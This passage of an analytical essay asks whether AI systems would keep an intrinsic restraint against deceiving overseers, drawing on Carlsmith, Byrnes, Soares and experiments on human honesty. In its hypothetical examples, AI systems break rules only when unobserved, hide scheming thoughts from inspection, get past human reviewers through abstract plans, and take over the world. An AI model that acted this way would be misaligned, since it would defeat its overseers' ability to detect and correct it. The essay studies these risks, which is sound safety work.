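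Carlsmith shows that many of these restraints stop mattering when a system can win very easily and in many different ways. If success is nearly certain, the system can ignore the consequences of failure, so even a slight preference for the result is enough to motivate it. And if there are many routes to success, it can probably find one that does not trigger its inhibitions, as Soares feared. The usual argument for AI takeover assumes this level of power, and Carlsmith thinks many sceptics doubt the conclusion because they doubt that assumption.

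In a classic example, a system that wants to make one paperclip takes over the world to check that it has made it. Suppose the system is already 99.9 per cent sure that the paperclip exists, and controlling the world would make it completely sure. If the attempt has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and failure would mean losing the paperclip, then trying lowers its chance of having a paperclip from 99.9 to 99 per cent, so it does better by not trying.

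The number of ways a system can win also matters. If it can win only by lying to people or by breaking into data centres, its developers need to give it inhibitions against those two things, and fairly crude training might be enough. They would have to anticipate far more if it had ten thousand ways to win. So greater power can make the same conscience less effective, even though c has not changed for any particular act. The worked example with the four stages leaves this out, so it makes the system with a restraint of 60 look safer than it is.

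Other philosophers and Barnett had made parts of this argument earlier, some while criticizing Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking. Carlsmith accepted in the comments that the report's discussion of why AI systems would seek power was one of its weakest parts. He now sees no clean argument that systems that couldn't take over easily will try to, only a list of difficulties that becomes more worrying as takeover gets easier.

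### What honesty under supervision reveals

We can learn something about an agent's restraint from its honest conduct. If it notices a chance to deceive and stays honest, the deception condition implies that c is at least pS + (1 − p)F − H. In the four-stage example, this minimum is −60 under close supervision and −5 when the overseers check less often. An agent with no conscience would stay honest in both cases, so honesty there is no evidence of conscience. At the third stage the minimum is 25, which is still only half the goal divergence.

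Twenty years of honesty under a good auditor are therefore weak evidence of how the accountant would behave without one. The dice experiments are better evidence, but only about small sums. Most people who have had both great power and a great deal to gain were rulers, and many of them behaved badly.

Even the third stage may reveal less than it seems to. An agent that expects to become more powerful has an extra reason to be honest now, because the trust it gains will give it better opportunities later. If this raised the value of honest work from 100 to 130, the minimum at the third stage would fall from 25 to −5. The demons could not learn from Decker's months of good behaviour what he would do with super-strength, and he had good reason to let them continue with their plan.

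Developers do have advantages that the demons and the accountant's employer lack. They can put the same AI system in a simulated office a thousand times, varying how closely anyone seems to be watching and how much it could gain by cheating. If it cheats, they can retrain it and run the tests again. An employer gets only one try with each accountant, can't undo a theft, and would probably lose her if she found out that the unread invoices were a trap.

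Such tests are informative only if the system believes the opportunity is real. An unread invoice is easy to fake, but a chance to escape all human control is much harder. Retraining after a failed test might improve the system's character, or it might teach the system to recognise tests. Developers can learn most by relaxing supervision in small steps while they can still correct the system, because its choices then provide evidence about c and a mistake is not yet a disaster. Honest behaviour at one step is a reason to try the next, but it doesn't establish what the system would do several steps later.

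## The reply that people have social drives that AI systems may lack

The accountant may also leave the money alone because taking it would make her feel like a thief. If so, she would stay honest even if she badly wanted the money and the auditor were away. In the model, this feeling is part of c, her intrinsic restraint. With her usual numbers and no restraint, she would steal once her chance of escaping detection passed 91 per cent. A restraint of 30 would raise that threshold to 96 per cent. A defender of the consequentialist deception argument can say that people have this restraint because evolution gave them social drives, and that an AI system will lack it unless somebody builds it in.

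Steven Byrnes expects ruthless AI, but he concedes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that his own side has to explain why people are not ruthless. Some pessimists say people just aren't clever or reflective enough to be ruthless, which he finds unsatisfying. He proposes that human brains contain a signal he calls Approval Reward, which makes other people's approval, real or imagined, feel good.

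### How Approval Reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. The rule that sets the score is called the reward function. Byrnes thinks the brain learns in a similar way, from a built-in reward function that makes pain bad, makes food good when we are hungry, and includes dozens of other drives.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Suppose the accountant is showing a colleague the month's figures. If the colleague seems pleased with her, her brain produces a positive reward, and if the colleague seems annoyed, a negative one. The signal is stronger if she sees the colleague as a friend and if the conversation matters to her, so she cares more about the opinion of a manager she admires than about a stranger's.

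The colleague does not have to be there, because the brain's reward function responds to thoughts as well as events. Imagining the colleague's reaction immediately gives the accountant a fainter version of the same feeling. Byrnes thinks this is addictive, and guesses that some people turn their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When the imagined reaction is good, the feeling is pride. He thinks pride also explains how people stick to long plans, since someone saving for a car can feel proud of saving from the first day.

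The drive could keep people honest even when nobody is watching. If the accountant, alone in the office, starts to plan a false invoice, she may imagine what her colleagues would think of it and feel bad before she has done anything, even if she knows they will never find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the fear. He thinks the effect on how people behave when unwatched may be very small, and that other considerations push people towards breaking rules when they are confident of getting away with it.

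The drive restrains people from doing what their friends and heroes dislike, which need not be deception. Byrnes's examples of norms that people pick up in this way include being honest, being ruthless and wearing a halter top. An accountant trained among people who admired clever fraud might feel proud of her false invoice, which would make c negative. This dependence on other people's views fits the large differences between countries in the lost-wallet experiment better than a universal dislike of dishonesty would.

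The drive can even motivate people to deceive. Byrnes thinks the wish for credit and the fear of blame cause a good deal of sugar-coating, lying and feigned ignorance. An employee who hides a mistake from a manager she admires is deceiving her overseer because she wants that overseer's approval. So Approval Reward can explain the accountant's honesty only if the people whose opinion she cares about admire honest accountants.

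### Why rewards may teach a machine only to look good

If approval helps to make people honest, developers might reward an AI system whenever it behaves honestly. Byrnes thinks this would fail. He imagines secretly pressing a reward button each time he notices his robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would come to want him to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them, and would be ruthless and deceptive underneath.

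His reason, set out in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), is that the reward depends only on what an observer can see, so a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a system has 100 chances to break a rule during training. On 95 of them, its overseers would catch it and take away 20 points. On the other five, it would gain 1 point and nobody would notice.

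| What the system does | Points |
|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 0 |
| Always breaks the rule | −1,895 |
| Breaks the rule only when nobody would notice | 5 |

Training strengthens whatever scores best, so it favours a system that breaks the rule only when nobody would notice. A harsher penalty would not change this, because such a system is never penalised.

However, the system has to recognise the five safe occasions. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that trying to cheat unnoticed may earn less than obedience if safe chances are rare and penalties are heavy. In this example, the objection holds if overseers caught more than one in 21 of the violations that the system thought were safe. Byrnes expects capable systems to learn which occasions are safe. Game-playing programs can already learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they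 turn blue, and he thinks "don't break rules if you might get caught" is the same sort of lesson.

Developers could also set traps by offering the system fake opportunities to misbehave and penalising it when it takes them. Byrnes replies by describing a man who tries to escape from prison several times and is harshly punished each time. If this had cured him of wanting to escape, he would stay behind during a riot even if the guards were dead, the door was open and a bus was waiting outside. Like Alexander's parable about the demons, this example is persuasive partly because we already know that a prisoner wants to be free. The example with points does not need such a desire, because the training itself rewards violations that nobody notices.

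Byrnes argues that Approval Reward avoids the problem because it depends on a person's thoughts. The accountant can hide a false invoice from the auditor, but her brain's reward function has access to her plans, so she can feel bad about a fraud that no one else could discover.

### What Byrnes predicts for different AI systems

Byrnes makes different predictions for different kinds of AI, and he considers the case of ideal utility maximisers the clearest. These are theoretical agents that always choose the action with the best expected results. As far as he can tell, Approval Reward has no place in that framework under common assumptions. Such an agent wants to keep its desires because having them helps to fulfil them, and has no separate wish to have desires that others would admire. But no real system is an ideal maximiser, so this prediction matters only if real systems come to resemble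 one.

He predicts that advanced AI built mainly by reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. He expects the first AI that can do everything people can do to be built this way, with learning methods similar to the brain's. Nobody knows how to write such a reward function, partly because nobody has fully worked out how Approval Reward works in people.

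He is much less sure about language models. They first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that brains have no equivalent of this. Training a model on text where the next word is "sorry" makes it more likely to write "sorry" itself. A person who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but she joins it only if she wants some or wants to fit in. A model can therefore pick up the habits of honest people without the drive that made them honest.

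Byrnes agrees that language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Other pessimists say this behaviour is fake or will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes writes "Beats me" about who is right, and adds that he doesn't expect language models to reach human-level generality anyway. Tests of current models are better evidence on this question than his theory.

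By February 2026 he had a firmer view of what would happen if language models did become superintelligent. In his dialogue, he argues that imitating people can't take an AI system far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence would have to get its ability from searching for actions that achieve results. He expects this to make it ruthless by default, whether it is a new kind of system or a modified language model.

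*Foom & Doom 2* describes how this might happen to a language model. Developers first select for nice behaviour, but they can't distinguish lasting niceness from niceness that will end when a good opportunity comes along, so the training strengthens both. They then train the model to succeed at tasks by any means that work, which favours ruthlessness. Byrnes calls his diagram of this process oversimplified and accepts that better training could reduce the damage.

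Several readers thought that Byrnes had left out possibilities. One thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could keep an AI system's character good by training it for character before and during its later learning. Byrnes answered that a system inventing new fields of knowledge without human help would need some objective measure of success, or its errors would build up. He argued that as it learned more from that measure, the niceness it had absorbed from human text would matter less. The reader replied that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often reinforces those values, and that an AI system might do the same. Neither could cite an experiment, because they were predicting the effects of a kind of learning that Byrnes thinks language models will never manage.

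### Institutions and the 99 per cent

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why institutions work. He argues that no real institution could survive if everyone were looking for ways to cheat it. If the designer of a tax office assumed that every official was a potential thief, they would have to decide who checks the officials, who checks the checkers, and what stops all of them from sharing the money. Byrnes thinks institutions last because something like 99 per cent of people want to follow norms for their own sake and are willing to punish those who don't. This figure is his rough estimate, and he cites no survey for it.

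The figure would matter for controls that make a fraud depend on several people. Suppose a fraud needs the accountant, her manager and the auditor, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing. All three will be willing in one case in a million. If half of all people were willing, it would be one case in eight, and if everyone were willing, the controls would stop nothing. Byrnes expects 0 per cent of future human-level AI systems to want to uphold norms for their own sake.

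His estimate is plausible if it means only that about 1 per cent of people are psychopaths. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues put the figure for adults at 1.2 per cent by the standard clinical checklist, and at 4.5 per cent across all the measures researchers have used. But people who aren't psychopaths may still lack the restraint to resist a safe temptation, as some of the telemarketing employees seemed to.

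A reader of *Social drives 2* also doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people enforce norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take the punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes suggested that it starts with ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters wanting different things for dinner. From these conflicts, people learn that anger usually means someone dislikes what another person is doing, and they can then use anger to show what they value. The reader found this plausible, but it means that Approval Reward can explain the 99 per cent only in combination with other drives.

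### People with weak social drives

If c comes from social drives, people whose social drives are weak should deceive more. Byrnes thinks sociopaths are an example. He conjectures that their bodies react weakly to stress and excitement, and that this weakens their social drives but not drives such as hunger. He cites the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths tend to try to get people to pity them, and says that for someone who hardly feels Approval Reward, this is just an effective strategy with no downsides.

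Psychopathy is the closest category in research to people who lack social drives, but it is hard to use as a test because the standard clinical measure, Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, counts lying toward the score. Two of its 20 items are pathological lying and manipulating others, so if a study finds that people with high scores lie more, that is partly a result of how they were scored.

A fairer test measures cheating separately from psychopathy. Abe, Greene and Kiehl (2018) scanned the brains of 67 prisoners who could win money by falsely claiming to have predicted coin tosses. Among those who cheated, prisoners with higher psychopathy scores had less activity in a brain region associated with inner conflict, and the lower activity went with faster decisions. We would expect this if cheating troubled them less, but it does not show that they cheated more often.

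Evidence from workplaces is less favourable to the reply. In a 2012 meta-analysis, O'Boyle and colleagues found that psychopathy had a correlation below 0.1 with counterproductive behaviour at work, such as theft, while narcissism and Machiavellianism had stronger correlations. This may be because psychopaths hide their misconduct well, or because fear of punishment keeps many of them honest. Differences in c should show up most clearly when people feel safe from detection, but most workplace studies don't isolate those occasions. Psychopathy also tends to come with impulsiveness, so psychopaths are not simply careful planners without a conscience.

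Byrnes also claims that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others accidentally teach them to fake empathy better. In a 1992 Canadian study, Rice, Harris and Cormier found that psychopaths who had been through a therapy programme at a secure hospital committed more violent crimes after release than similar men who had not. The programme was unusual, and the study measured violence rather than faked empathy, so it only weakly supports Byrnes's claim. Still, it suggests that training which works on most people may fail on someone who lacks the drives it relies on.

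### Emotions that other people can read

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explains how a conscience might benefit the person who has it. He imagines a good cook and a good manager who could run a successful restaurant together. The cook could take kickbacks from suppliers and the manager could falsify the accounts, and neither could catch the other. If both cared only about money, each would expect the other to cheat, so they would never open the restaurant. But they could open it if each could see that the other would feel too guilty to cheat.

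Frank argues that emotions such as guilt are useful because they show in people's faces and voices and are hard to fake. The accountant's conscience costs her the money she could have stolen, but it may also be why her employer trusted her with the accounts. In the deception condition, an agent whose c is visible gets access to opportunities with a higher H.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier makes a similar argument about rational agents. He describes people as translucent, meaning that others can judge, imperfectly but better than by chance, whether they will cooperate. Suppose that cheating a trusting partner is worth 3, cooperating is worth 2, making no deal is worth 1 and being cheated is worth 0. If half the population is honest, honest people do better than cheats on his model only if two honest people recognise each other more than three times as often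 as a cheat fools an honest person. That threshold falls to slightly more than twice as often if nine in ten people are honest, and rises to eleven times as often if only one in ten is.

People do seem to be translucent to some extent. In an experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), strangers talked for half an hour and then predicted better than chance who would cooperate with them in a one-off game. But people are poor at spotting individual lies. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

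One reader who responded to Byrnes's dialogue gave a similar explanation for human honesty. The reader thought pretending to care about friends while exploiting them would fail badly, because people are "transparent to each other" and keeping up two stories takes effort. The reader expected AI systems to be even more transparent, partly because developers can look inside them.

Byrnes disagreed that keeping up two stories is hard, since people do it whenever they talk about the characters in a television programme and then about the actors. He thinks lying is tiring mostly because it is emotionally unpleasant. He also doubted that looking inside an AI system would solve the problem. If developers found that it was scheming and trained a new one in the same way, the new one would scheme too. If they penalised a system for thoughts that looked like scheming, they would teach it to hide those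 thoughts.

That answer creates a difficulty for Byrnes's own theory, because Approval Reward also depends on thoughts. By the same reasoning, it should teach people to hide their thoughts from themselves. To some extent it does, since Byrnes says people avoid feeling bad about upsetting someone by ignoring that person or deciding that the person is unimportant. Yet on his account most people still end up wanting to follow norms. So either a reward based on an imperfect reading of a system's thoughts can instil some real restraint, or the human version has a feature he has not yet identified.

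Another reader suggested that ruthless AI systems might never gain much power, because people and other AI systems would recognise them and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes replied that a clever ruthless system would behave well whenever that benefited it, unless others could read its mind. Frank's explanation also depends on others being able to tell what someone is feeling. Guilt is informative because people can't easily control whether it shows, but a language model can produce an apology whether or not it has anything like guilt.

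### Rules for people who judge badly

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different reason why people need rules against lying and stealing. People who gain power tend to convince themselves sincerely that what benefits them is good for everyone. If the accountant concludes that it would be right to steal just this once, she has more reason to distrust her reasoning than to steal.

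In another essay that month, Yudkowsky suggested that evolution may have given people ethical inhibitions because they are too confident that they won't get caught. Suppose the accountant thinks p is 0.99 when it is actually 0.9. Without a restraint, she expects fraud to be worth 144.5 and commits it, although it is worth only 95, less than honest work. A restraint of 50 would prevent this mistake.

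If restraint is partly a remedy for bad judgement, a system that estimated p accurately would not need it. That makes AI systems less likely to develop restraint on their own as they become more capable. It does not imply that a person with better judgement would lose the restraint she already has. Yudkowsky's account is also compatible with Byrnes's, since Byrnes is trying to explain how restraint works, while Yudkowsky, like Frank, explains why it was worth having.

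### Whether training could do what evolution did

The two readers who argued about whether honesty can be taught also disagreed about what evolution contributed. The defender of Soares appealed to built-in biases, and the objector answered that genes are too short to specify anything very unnatural. The objector added that people's biases can't be very precise, because they survive a wide range of conditions, and that researchers who want to copy these biases have billions of people to study.

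The defender agreed that genes do not contain a rule against deception. They contain rough substitutes, such as empathy and a sense of reciprocity, which the defender thought fail too often to be worth copying. Whether they are worth copying depends on what developers need. The dice experiments suggest that these substitutes may be good enough for an office, but they would not be for a system that could do enormous damage with a single deception.

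The reader who thought that people are transparent to each other also thought training could repeat what evolution did. Some people are sociopaths, so evolution could have made everyone that way, but most people aren't. The reader's explanation was that the pressure to seem like good allies produced people who really were. Similar pressure on AI systems would probably work too, even if the mechanism inside them was quite different.

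Byrnes replied that this compares training to the wrong process. Evolution produced the brain's reward function over many generations, and each person then learns from it during a single lifetime. AI developers usually write the reward function themselves, so they don't select among reward functions as evolution did. In principle, they could search for reward functions that produce honest systems, but they would need a way to tell which systems were honest.

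Byrnes also tries to explain why evolution did not make people ruthless. He argues that someone who cared only about having many grandchildren could copy anything a loving parent does, and so should have at least as many. He answers that evolution had no way to build such a drive into the brain, and that people aren't good enough at long-term planning to benefit from it. He thinks neither limit would apply to AI. If he is right, human kindness results partly from these limits, which makes it weaker evidence about more capable agents.

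### Whether designers could supply the drive

Approval Reward is still a hypothesis. Byrnes traces it to small groups of cells in the brain's hypothalamus, and says that to his knowledge nobody has identified some of the most important ones. People show restraint whether or not he is right about the anatomy. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a broader theory that people have psychological mechanisms for learning the rules around them, following them and punishing those who break them. But a programmer would need much more detail than this to copy the human drive.

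If a drive explains why the accountant is honest, then AI developers might be able to build one like it. Byrnes is working on this. He also considers improving on the human version, for example by making a system treat everyone as a friend so that it never feels spite. He worries this might not work, because a system without spite may be unable to understand spiteful people in the way the drive requires. He also thinks a kind person might be the product of a human body and a childhood among other people at human speed, which developers could not realistically give an AI system.

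One reader expected the market to help because customers would refuse to buy AI systems that behave badly. Byrnes thinks the market will correct only the faults that people can see. A company will fix a model that tells obvious lies, but a model that schemes successfully will look well behaved and could make its developers a lot of money until it turns on them. He also estimates that about 1,000 times more money and effort goes into making reinforcement-learning agents powerful than into making them safe.

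Even a successful copy of the drive might not keep an AI system honest. A reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* pointed out that people can't edit their own minds and find it hard to fool everyone around them, but an advanced AI system might be able to do both. Byrnes shares this concern. Another reader claimed to have done something like editing their own mind, by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character they chose. They reported feeling proud of selfish acts afterwards, which had almost never happened before.

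Powerful people can do much the same by surrounding themselves with flatterers, and Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is one reason they do. The accountant can't choose her colleagues, but an AI system that could choose or invent its own audience might pick one that approved of its false invoices.

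## Whether human honesty would survive greater ability

Even if the accountant has a conscience, whatever produced it, a defender of the consequentialist deception argument can say that it restrains her only because she isn't capable or reflective enough to get around it. If she could think of thousands of ways to take the money, one of them might not trouble her. Her intrinsic restraint, c in the deception condition, would then shrink as her ability grew.

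### Aversions that miss abstract plans

Soares makes this case with his story about the biology laboratory, in which a system trained to shut down deceptive thoughts still gets past human review. When its reasoning keeps stalling, the system translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted links. Some points stand for the reviewers, and the links record how carefully each reviewer tends to check. A brute-force search of the network finds a solution, which is to send a dozen small requests first and then wait for a particular weekday. The system's aversion to deception never activates, because it learned to recognise deception only in ordinary descriptions. Developers could extend the aversion to abstract networks, but Soares thinks this might damage the system's ability to play strategy games, which it represents in the same format.

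*Deep Deceptiveness* argues that a trained aversion to deception "can fail to bind" to such abstract plans. In an extreme case, the system decides it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. Failing to copy its own aversion into the new AI is not a deceptive act, so the aversion might not prevent it. Similarly, Köbis and colleagues have found that people cheat more when they can delegate a task to a machine.

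He makes this point with a comparison to people who wouldn't stab a hundred civilians but might drop a nuclear bomb. Likewise, an immature AI system's refusal to tell obvious lies would be little evidence about what it will do once it can plan more abstractly.

Surveys support what he says about bombs. In 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that a majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike killing two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. People can also make such decisions easier by changing what they believe about the victims. Danielson (2024) found that when people consider bombings that put unidentified bystanders at risk, they often assume the bystanders are guilty unless proven innocent.

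But besides being more abstract than the stabbing, the bomb might end a war, while the stabbing achieves nothing. Someone who approves of the bomb may feel the full horror of it and believe that the benefit is greater, which would increase S without changing c. A fairer test would change only the act and keep the result the same. The trolley problem does this, because one person dies and five survive whether someone diverts a runaway trolley or pushes a man in front of it. In a 2020 study of 70,000 people in 42 countries, Awad and colleagues found that about 81 per cent approved of diverting the trolley and 51 per cent approved of pushing the man. So people's restraint depends partly on the means, as Soares's argument requires, although about half of them gave an answer that doesn't depend on the means.

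### Whether an aversion can become a value

Byrnes replied under Soares's post that the imagined system was doomed from the start, because it used its intelligence only for its laboratory work and its aversion to deception was an unthinking reflex. He imagined a system that also had a strong desire to be honest and helpful, and endorsed that desire when it thought about it. Such a system would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead its supervisors, be relieved to find and remove them, and put the same effort into explaining itself clearly.

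He did not claim to know how to build one. He wrote "Maybe, maybe not, I dunno" about whether a system would come to endorse honesty if developers punished it for deceptive motives and rewarded it for helpful ones. He pointed out that nearly everyone's brain rewards them for eating ice cream, yet some people think ice cream is wonderful and others see their craving for it as an enemy. The same reward can therefore produce a desire that a person endorses or one that she tries to overcome.

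The reader who defended Soares, and who thought honesty harder to teach than engineering, expected the aversion to lose in most cases. They thought training would produce little more than flinches, like a person's after touching a hot stove. To turn the flinches into a value, the system would have to notice that some of its thoughts were blocked, investigate, and work out what the blocks were for. The system in the story begins to escape its flinches in the same way, and the reader doubted that many would survive.

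Byrnes saw no reason why the desire to be honest should lose to the desire to invent things. Each makes the other harder to satisfy, so the result could depend on which is stronger or came first. He accepted, though, that punishing dishonesty may work less well than rewarding honesty. If deception feels bad to a system, asking whether a plan is deceptive also feels slightly bad, so the system may avoid asking. He compared this to people who don't look for flaws in their own plans because they would hate to find any. He thought a system could learn to ask anyway, as some people do.

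Another reader proposed an aversion that also covers attempts to get round it. A plan to look for ways to get the benefits of deception without technically deceiving anyone would itself count as deceptive. The system might still stumble on a misleading plan, but it wouldn't be searching for one. The accountant seems to have this kind of aversion, since she would be ashamed to spend an evening looking for a kind of theft that she could call something else. The reader conceded that the system would have to recognise deception however it reframed a problem, and was unsure whether training could achieve this.

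One of Byrnes's critics also argued that a system can't hold a stable, considered commitment to honesty until it is coherent and reflective, and by then it may be dangerous. Byrnes answered that an immature system would be easier to contain, so cruder habits could keep it safe until it could form such a commitment. The critic thought the danger would come when the system first examined those habits and saw that they didn't amount to obedience. Neither had evidence from a real system at this stage, but people have all reached it, so their behaviour is the best available test of whether a trained aversion survives reflection.

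### Choosing not to know

If people's restraint is easy to get round, we would expect them to take an easy way round it when offered one. To test this, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let participants either take $6 and leave a stranger $1 or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When participants could see all the payments, 74 per cent chose the equal split.

Other participants saw only their own payments. A coin toss had decided whether the $6 option would leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and they could click a button to find out which, for free. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44 per cent didn't click, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. When the $6 option left the stranger with $1, only 37 per cent of participants chose the equal split, half the rate among participants who saw both people's payments.

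Concern for the stranger's welfare can't explain this drop. Suppose a dollar for the stranger is worth v dollars to the participant. When she can see the payments, the equal split is worth 5 + 5v to her and the selfish option 6 + v, so she shares if v is above 0.25. When the payments are hidden, taking $6 without looking is worth 6 + 3v on average. If she looks and then chooses, she gets 5 + 5v half the time and 6 + 5v the other half, an average of 5.5 + 5v. That is greater than 6 + 3v exactly when v is above 0.25. So anyone who shares for the stranger's sake when she can see the payments should also click the button.

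*Exploiting moral wiggle room* concludes that many participants share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions a kinder explanation, that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Either way, they are restrained by knowing that their choice would hurt someone, and they can escape that restraint by not finding out.

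The finding has held up fairly well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, worried that people might have skipped the button out of laziness, so they used two folders that took equal effort to open. They also kept the choices anonymous, even to the experimenters. Equal splits fell from 78 to 22 per cent, although only 54 students took part, half of them as recipients. *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), found a smaller effect. Forty per cent of people avoided the information, and the share of generous choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone was informed.

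Some people stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse to be selfish. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) also reports a test in which participants divided money between two charities, so they had nothing to gain from ignorance. About 20 per cent still left the payments hidden, compared with 23 per cent when their own money was at stake. Some were probably inattentive, and others may have wanted to avoid a hard choice. Participants in the experiment made decisions both with and without hidden payments. About 61 per cent were generous both times, 19 per cent were selfish both times, and only 17 per cent were generous when they could see the payments and selfish when they could avoid seeing them.

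Small details of the set-up also strongly affect how many people stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, report that the share ranges from 16 to 73 per cent across studies. In one experiment it fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to look, and fell further when they were shown the information unless they declined it.

These experiments are about generosity, and nobody in them has to deceive an overseer. They do show that some people's restraint disappears when they can arrange not to know what they are doing. An accountant like this might never falsify a figure but also never ask why a supplier who pays for her holidays sends such high invoices. However, if people were honest only because they couldn't find a way round their consciences, nearly everyone should have left the button alone, since that takes no intelligence,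 but most people pressed it.

### Excuses

People can also know exactly what they are doing and find a description of it that doesn't bother them. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. On his account, moral standards control behaviour through the self-reproach that people expect to feel, and people have several ways to switch it off. They can give the act a worthy purpose or a milder name, or compare it with something worse. They can say that somebody else ordered it or that everyone does it. They can ignore the harm, or decide that the victim deserved it or hardly counts as a person. An embezzling accountant might tell herself that she is borrowing the money, that the directors waste far more, and that the insurers will pay.

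In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson asked students to punish other people's bad decisions with electric shocks, which were not real. The students chose stronger shocks if they had overheard someone describe those people as animals, and also if they shared responsibility for the punishment with others. In a 2005 study of American prison staff, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo found that those who carried out executions used these justifications more than other staff did. The study can't show whether the justifications enabled them to do the work or were a response to it. A 2014 meta-analysis by Gini and colleagues, covering 27 samples of children and teenagers, found a correlation of 0.28 between the use of such justifications, known as moral disengagement, and aggression. This modest correlation comes largely from questionnaires, so some of the answers may be excuses that people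 made up afterwards.

An experiment by Konow in 2000, which Spiekermann describes, comes closer to showing that self-interest changes what people think is right. Pairs of participants each stuffed ten envelopes, but one of them was arbitrarily paid more per envelope. That person then divided their joint earnings and on average kept 59 per cent. The same people then divided money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing to gain, and still gave more to the one with the higher rate. A control group who had never divided money for themselves split it equally. Some people seem to have come to believe a bad argument after profiting from it.

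For someone who can do this, c is smaller than it looks, and a more capable person might produce more convincing excuses. But the excuses on Bandura's list are easy to think of. Even a seven-year-old can say that everyone else was doing it. If finding an excuse were the only obstacle to dishonesty, ordinary people would already have overcome it. More likely, most people can think of the excuse but don't quite believe it. It is unclear whether greater intelligence would make them more likely to believe it, since an able accountant can invent a better story about why the money is really hers but is also better at finding the flaw in it.

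### Using ability to stay honest

Reflection might even strengthen honesty. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues pooled experiments that pushed people to rely on intuition, for example by hurrying them. When the victim of a lie was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, people who relied on intuition lied more than those who could reflect. When the victim was a particular person, relying on intuition made no clear difference. The first result is the opposite of what we would expect if thinking mainly helped people overcome their scruples. But some of the experiments tried to tire people's self-control, using methods whose effects have replicated poorly, and having a little more time to think is very different from having much greater ability.

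Years of moral reflection seem to change behaviour less than one might hope. In 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as giving to charity, answering students' emails and responding honestly to the survey itself. The ethicists held stricter views on some questions but behaved about the same. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that specialist ethics books were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books. So studying morality may not make people honest, but it doesn't seem to lead many of them to give up honesty either. Kurschilgen, an economist, notes that little is known about how moral reflection changes behaviour when people disagree about what is right.

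Someone who values honesty can also use her ability to protect it. The accountant might ask for a second signature on her own payments because she knows she could one day be short of money. Experiments on wilful ignorance show slight signs of this behaviour. According to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, participants who chose to look at the hidden payments were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who simply received the information. Most of them probably already cared about the stranger and looked for that reason. Grossman and Hua also describe a few people who avoid information in order to stay generous, because knowing what generosity would cost might tempt them, but they call this rare and fragile.

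Byrnes says elsewhere that he is not satisfied with lack of cleverness as an explanation of human kindness. His own explanation, Approval Reward, gives people a motive they can use their intelligence to act on. The dice experiments also count against the idea that restraint declines steadily as ability rises, because the abler participants were no more dishonest than the others. However, none of them was more than slightly cleverer than the people who designed the experiments.

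### What the restraint is attached to

Much of this disagreement is about whether c belongs to particular acts, such as writing a false figure or lying to the auditor, or to an outcome, that the auditor believes something false because the accountant wanted him to. These possibilities are hard to tell apart while the accountant knows only a few ways to deceive him.

With her usual numbers and a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, the accountant whose restraint is 60 stays honest, because a false invoice is worth less to her than the 100 she gets from honest work. Suppose she now sees that she could time the auditor's visits so that he never looks at one of the accounts. She wouldn't have to state anything false, and her chance of escaping detection would be the same. If her restraint applies only to giving false figures, c is 0 for this plan, which is then worth 144.5, so she steals.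 If it applies to misleading the auditor, c is still 60 and she stays honest.

Greater ability makes the difference larger. Suppose each new way of deceiving the auditor has a 1 per cent chance of not resembling anything she has learned to dislike. If she can think of ten, the chance that at least one doesn't trouble her conscience is about 10 per cent. With a hundred it is 63 per cent, and with five hundred it is over 99 per cent. This assumes the chances are independent, which favours Soares's argument, because someone who recognises one disguised fraud will probably recognise similar ones. If she instead objects to the outcome, that the auditor is misled, finding more methods doesn't help her get around the objection, and understanding the auditor better makes it easier for her to see which plans would mislead him.

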